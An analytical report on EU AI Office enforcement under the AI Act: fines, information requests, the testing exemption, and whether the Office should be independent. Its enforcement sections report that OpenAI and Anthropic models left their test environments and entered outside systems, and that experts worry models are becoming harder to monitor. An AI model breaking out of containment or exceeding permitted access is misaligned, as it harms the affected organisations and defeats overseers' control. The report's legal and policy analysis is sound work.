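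Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, caps a fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on models, mishandled an information request, ignored an order or refused access for an evaluation.

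A provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

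### What the omnibus added: AI systems

The omnibus enlarged the Office's remit over AI systems but left the powers described so far unchanged. Under the original Act, the Office could already supervise systems that a provider had built on its own model. The European Parliament and Council made that competence exclusive and extended it to companies in the provider's group and to the largest platforms and search engines.

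The Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over the models underneath them:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Binding request | Voluntary request or binding decision |
| On-site inspection | No express power | Business premises in the EU, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches; 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses |
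| Smaller companies | The higher limit applies | The lower limit applies |
| Daily penalties | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could thus pay up to about €2.7 million for each day it resisted an inspection concerning its chatbot. If it withheld access to the model behind the chatbot, the Commission would have to use the fining procedure. The difference may matter less in practice, because most large model providers also sell chatbots. The Office may use what it collects about a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules on models, so it appears to be allowed to use evidence from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model.

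The legislators were stricter about evidence gathered under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, the platform's AI tool. That case falls under the Digital Services Act. Under the omnibus, the Office could use information from the investigation to enforce the AI Act only if the company agreed.

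For now, the Office can mainly enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules against these systems, since most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, the Office will also be responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, through certification bodies acting on its behalf, and providers will report serious incidents to it.

National authorities still supervise the sectors that the omnibus exempts, most systems that a company builds on someone else's model, and most deployers (the organisations that use a system). If a Spanish bank uses OpenAI's chatbot to answer customers, the Office supervises OpenAI and the Spanish authorities supervise the bank. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use.

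The Office and national authorities depend on each other for information. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the model's provider withholds information, it can turn to the Office, which must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises must send its request through its country's single point of contact. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission that they had one.

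## First enforcement steps and the dispute over pace, reach and independence

### From the first requests to possible proceedings

In July 2026, just before the Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had left their test environments and entered outside systems. OpenAI's models entered systems at Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, and Anthropic's entered those of three organisations. Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

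According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. That date is consistent with Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August), that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

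More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had picked those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

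The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely but not for ignoring it. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which a company that does not reply gets a second request and risks a fine for not responding only after that.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The experts discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. They told her that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's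 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

The Commission had not said which companies it was questioning until Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview covered on 12 October in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the July disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient.

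The reports leave some doubt about how many rounds of questions there were, but the Office most likely sent a general round in August and a second one about the incidents after the scientific panel's October meeting. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel has contributed questions to the requests since 9 October. The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel had discussed that subject in October, so its advice probably shaped the requests.

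The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. The Office briefed the members on its enforcement work. The members, appointed five months earlier, were still defining their own first projects and discussed what these should cover, including model evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information, for which we are currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the position when the article appeared on 6 December.

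### Is the Office too slow?

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act, so the complaint may depend on whether the notification came before the post. The complaint is also partly about the law, since in July the Office could not yet compel a provider to answer.

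Axel Voss's criticism is broader. According to Uuk, he said that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and belongs to the same German party, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

Other critics want the Commission to follow up its letters with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell called for this in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as computing power and test results, and argued that the EU needs its own means of checking.

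The Commission answers that its powers are new and that it is using them. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules", Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October, in a speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). For comparison, the largest platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act began in late August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, that December. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as fast. American regulators were no quicker. The Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

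But the Commission took another two years to fine X. A model developer would release several generations of models in that time, so, as Voss suggests, the normal pace of EU enforcement may still be too slow for this industry. The Commission could partly make up for this with interim measures or binding commitments, which do not have to wait for a fine.

Providers also have a case for a gentler approach. Mätzler, whose firm represents them, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". The companies understand their models better than any regulator does, and dialogue can give the Office technical information without weeks of legal correspondence. Both companies also made their July incidents public themselves. If disclosure leads straight to a fine, the next company may not report an incident, and the Scientific Panel already fears that many go unreported.

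The Office's experience before August counts against relying on cooperation alone, especially from the large providers it most needs to understand. In March, an official quoted in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but that larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data.

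The legislators left the choice of pace largely to the Commission. During the omnibus negotiations, a first compromise among member states would have required the Office to open proceedings over an AI system if it had a reasonable suspicion. The next draft only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, and the final text also uses "may". Christoph expects providers to judge how serious the EU is by which steps the Commission takes first, how it treats signatories of the code, and how it uses structured dialogue, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's summary of his analysis.

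The missing training summaries are probably a better test of enforcement pace than the hacking incidents, because checking whether a provider has published one raises no questions about secret testing or the limits of the Act. A company that released a model in autumn 2025 and still has no summary has had more than a year to write one, and the Office had already asked informally. Bringing such a case could quickly show that the Commission is willing to impose a fine, though a case about copyright paperwork would do little for safety.

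The Office has been slow outside enforcement as well. Applications for the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025, and seven months later 35 organisations and researchers were still asking when it would start, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026.

### Does the Act cover incidents in internal testing?

Both incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before that point. The Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents only if an argument like this one holds:

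1. The companies provide models with systemic risk in the EU, so Article 55 binds them.
2. Article 55 obliges them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while they develop a model.
3. A model that can leave its test environment and enter outside systems poses such a risk.
4. The exemption for testing does not protect a company that failed to manage this risk.
5. The failure continued after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers.

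The companies can hardly contest that Article 55 applies to them, since both sell highly capable models in Europe. The wording of Article 55(1)(b) also helps the Commission, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The legislators would have had little reason to mention development if nothing before release counted. A company's lawyers could reply that "development" refers to flaws that arise in development and do harm after release, such as a dangerous ability acquired in training.

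Whether the incidents involved a systemic risk is less obvious. The Act reserves the term for risks with a significant impact on the EU market or serious effects that can spread widely, and intrusions into a handful of organisations may not meet that threshold. But providers must assess what could happen, so a small incident can still be evidence that a provider missed a large risk. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says providers must consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent when managing systemic risk.

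The lawyers disagree most with the Commission about the exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" while a company is developing and testing a model. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews.

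Scannell has the better reading of the text. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, which Article 3 defines as supplying it for its intended purpose, and an escape does neither. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accident. The laboratory comparison is a good argument for what the law should say, but the legislators did not make the exemption depend on where the effects are felt.

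Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is easier to defend because it concerns how the company manages risk rather than the test itself. The theory is strongest if the company later released the model or already sold others under the same safety procedures, since Recital 25 of the Act says that the products of research must still comply once they go on the market. It is much weaker if the model never left the company except by accident.

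The Commission also probably cannot penalise a breach that ended before 2 August, so it would have to show that poor risk management continued after that date. This may be why the Office asked the companies what they have changed since. Evidence that a company changed little would strengthen the case against it.

None of this makes the requests unlawful. An escape during testing is plainly relevant to whether a company's released models are safe, and that is enough for a request under Article 91. The legal question becomes harder only when the Commission wants to order changes or impose a fine, and the EU courts would then make the final decision.

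If the courts sided with Scannell, the Office could do little about a developer's most capable models until their release, however dangerous they were in the laboratory. Parliament and the Council would then have to decide whether to amend the law, which Scannell said "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing. Developers would still have to obey other laws, as Article 2(8) states. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit in California accusing it of breaking the state's computer crime law. The company calls the suit completely without merit.

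### Should the Office leave the Commission?

The Office's efforts to promote AI and to enforce the rules are often discussed at the same meetings. In March 2026, the AI Board discussed both the Commission's plan for AI growth and the AI Act (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). At the Advisory Forum's November meeting, the Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work.

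The case for a separate agency is that people with growth targets and political superiors will find it hard to act against the companies whose products they want Europe to adopt. The commissioners who would vote on a fine also handle trade with the United States. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times investigation, fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, and von der Leyen and her colleagues have not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The US government opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it harms innovation. An agency with its own budget and a director whom the commissioners could not easily remove would be better protected from such pressure.

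Outsiders also find it hard to tell when politics has changed a decision. If the Office's specialists proposed a large fine and the college of commissioners chose a small one, the public might never learn of the proposal. An agency that published its own findings would at least let people see the difference.

The signs of political influence on model supervision are mixed so far. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of simplification and competitiveness around the omnibus, but considers the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that the Act still overregulates. The Commission has since questioned two of the most prominent American AI companies, while Virkkunen was pressing for an international agreement that the US government resists. The US government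 would find it harder to call the requests discriminatory because Chinese companies are being questioned too and the Federal Trade Commission is pursuing the same two American firms.

The first argument for keeping the AI Office inside the Commission is that EU law limits how far institutions can hand discretionary powers to separate bodies, a limit the Court of Justice has applied since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958. Agencies can still impose fines if legislators define their powers closely. The European Securities and Markets Authority, for example, can fine credit rating agencies. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are much vaguer and leave the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. Parliament and Council would probably have to write more precise rules before they could safely give that decision to an agency.

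A new agency would also take years to legislate for and staff, and the present Office might lose people and momentum in the meantime. And it would separate AI supervision from the DSA team. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, so both teams now deal with the same product. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface sees weak coordination as the main remaining gap between the two laws, according to Uuk. She recommends that the teams connect their risk assessments, which is easier while both sit in DG CNECT.

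The Commission's record in competition cases supports both sides. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, despite threats of retaliation from President Trump. But press reports said that the trade commissioner, who is not responsible for competition cases, had first held up the decision.

Several proposals would strengthen outside scrutiny without moving the Office. In an analysis summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter in spring 2026, Farrell recommends combining technical expertise like the British institute's with the EU's regulatory power, and giving more weight to the Scientific Panel, the Advisory Forum and outside evaluators. The open letter's signatories also want the EU to verify companies' claims. But the panel's own independence needs attention. The Commission's list of its members, last updated on 5 November, still included Alessandro Abate,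 who had become the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser that summer. If the list is current, one of the panel's independent experts also holds a senior post in the Office, which the panel advises.

The European Ombudsman is another check on the Commission. She can investigate it and make recommendations, but cannot overrule it. After an MEP complained of possible discrepancies between the Code of Practice and the Act's rules on reporting energy consumption, she asked the Commission for more clarity, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

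One possible compromise is to follow the model of medicines regulation, in which the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its scientific opinion, and the Commission then takes the legal decision. For AI, independent specialists would test models and publish what they find, while the Commission kept the power to fine. The commissioners could still be lenient for political reasons, but they would have to do so despite a published finding. This would also avoid most of the legal problem, because the testing agency would have no discretionary power to punish. However, the EU would have to recruit scarce model testers for a second body, or move the AI Safety unit out of the Office just as the Office's first cases begin.
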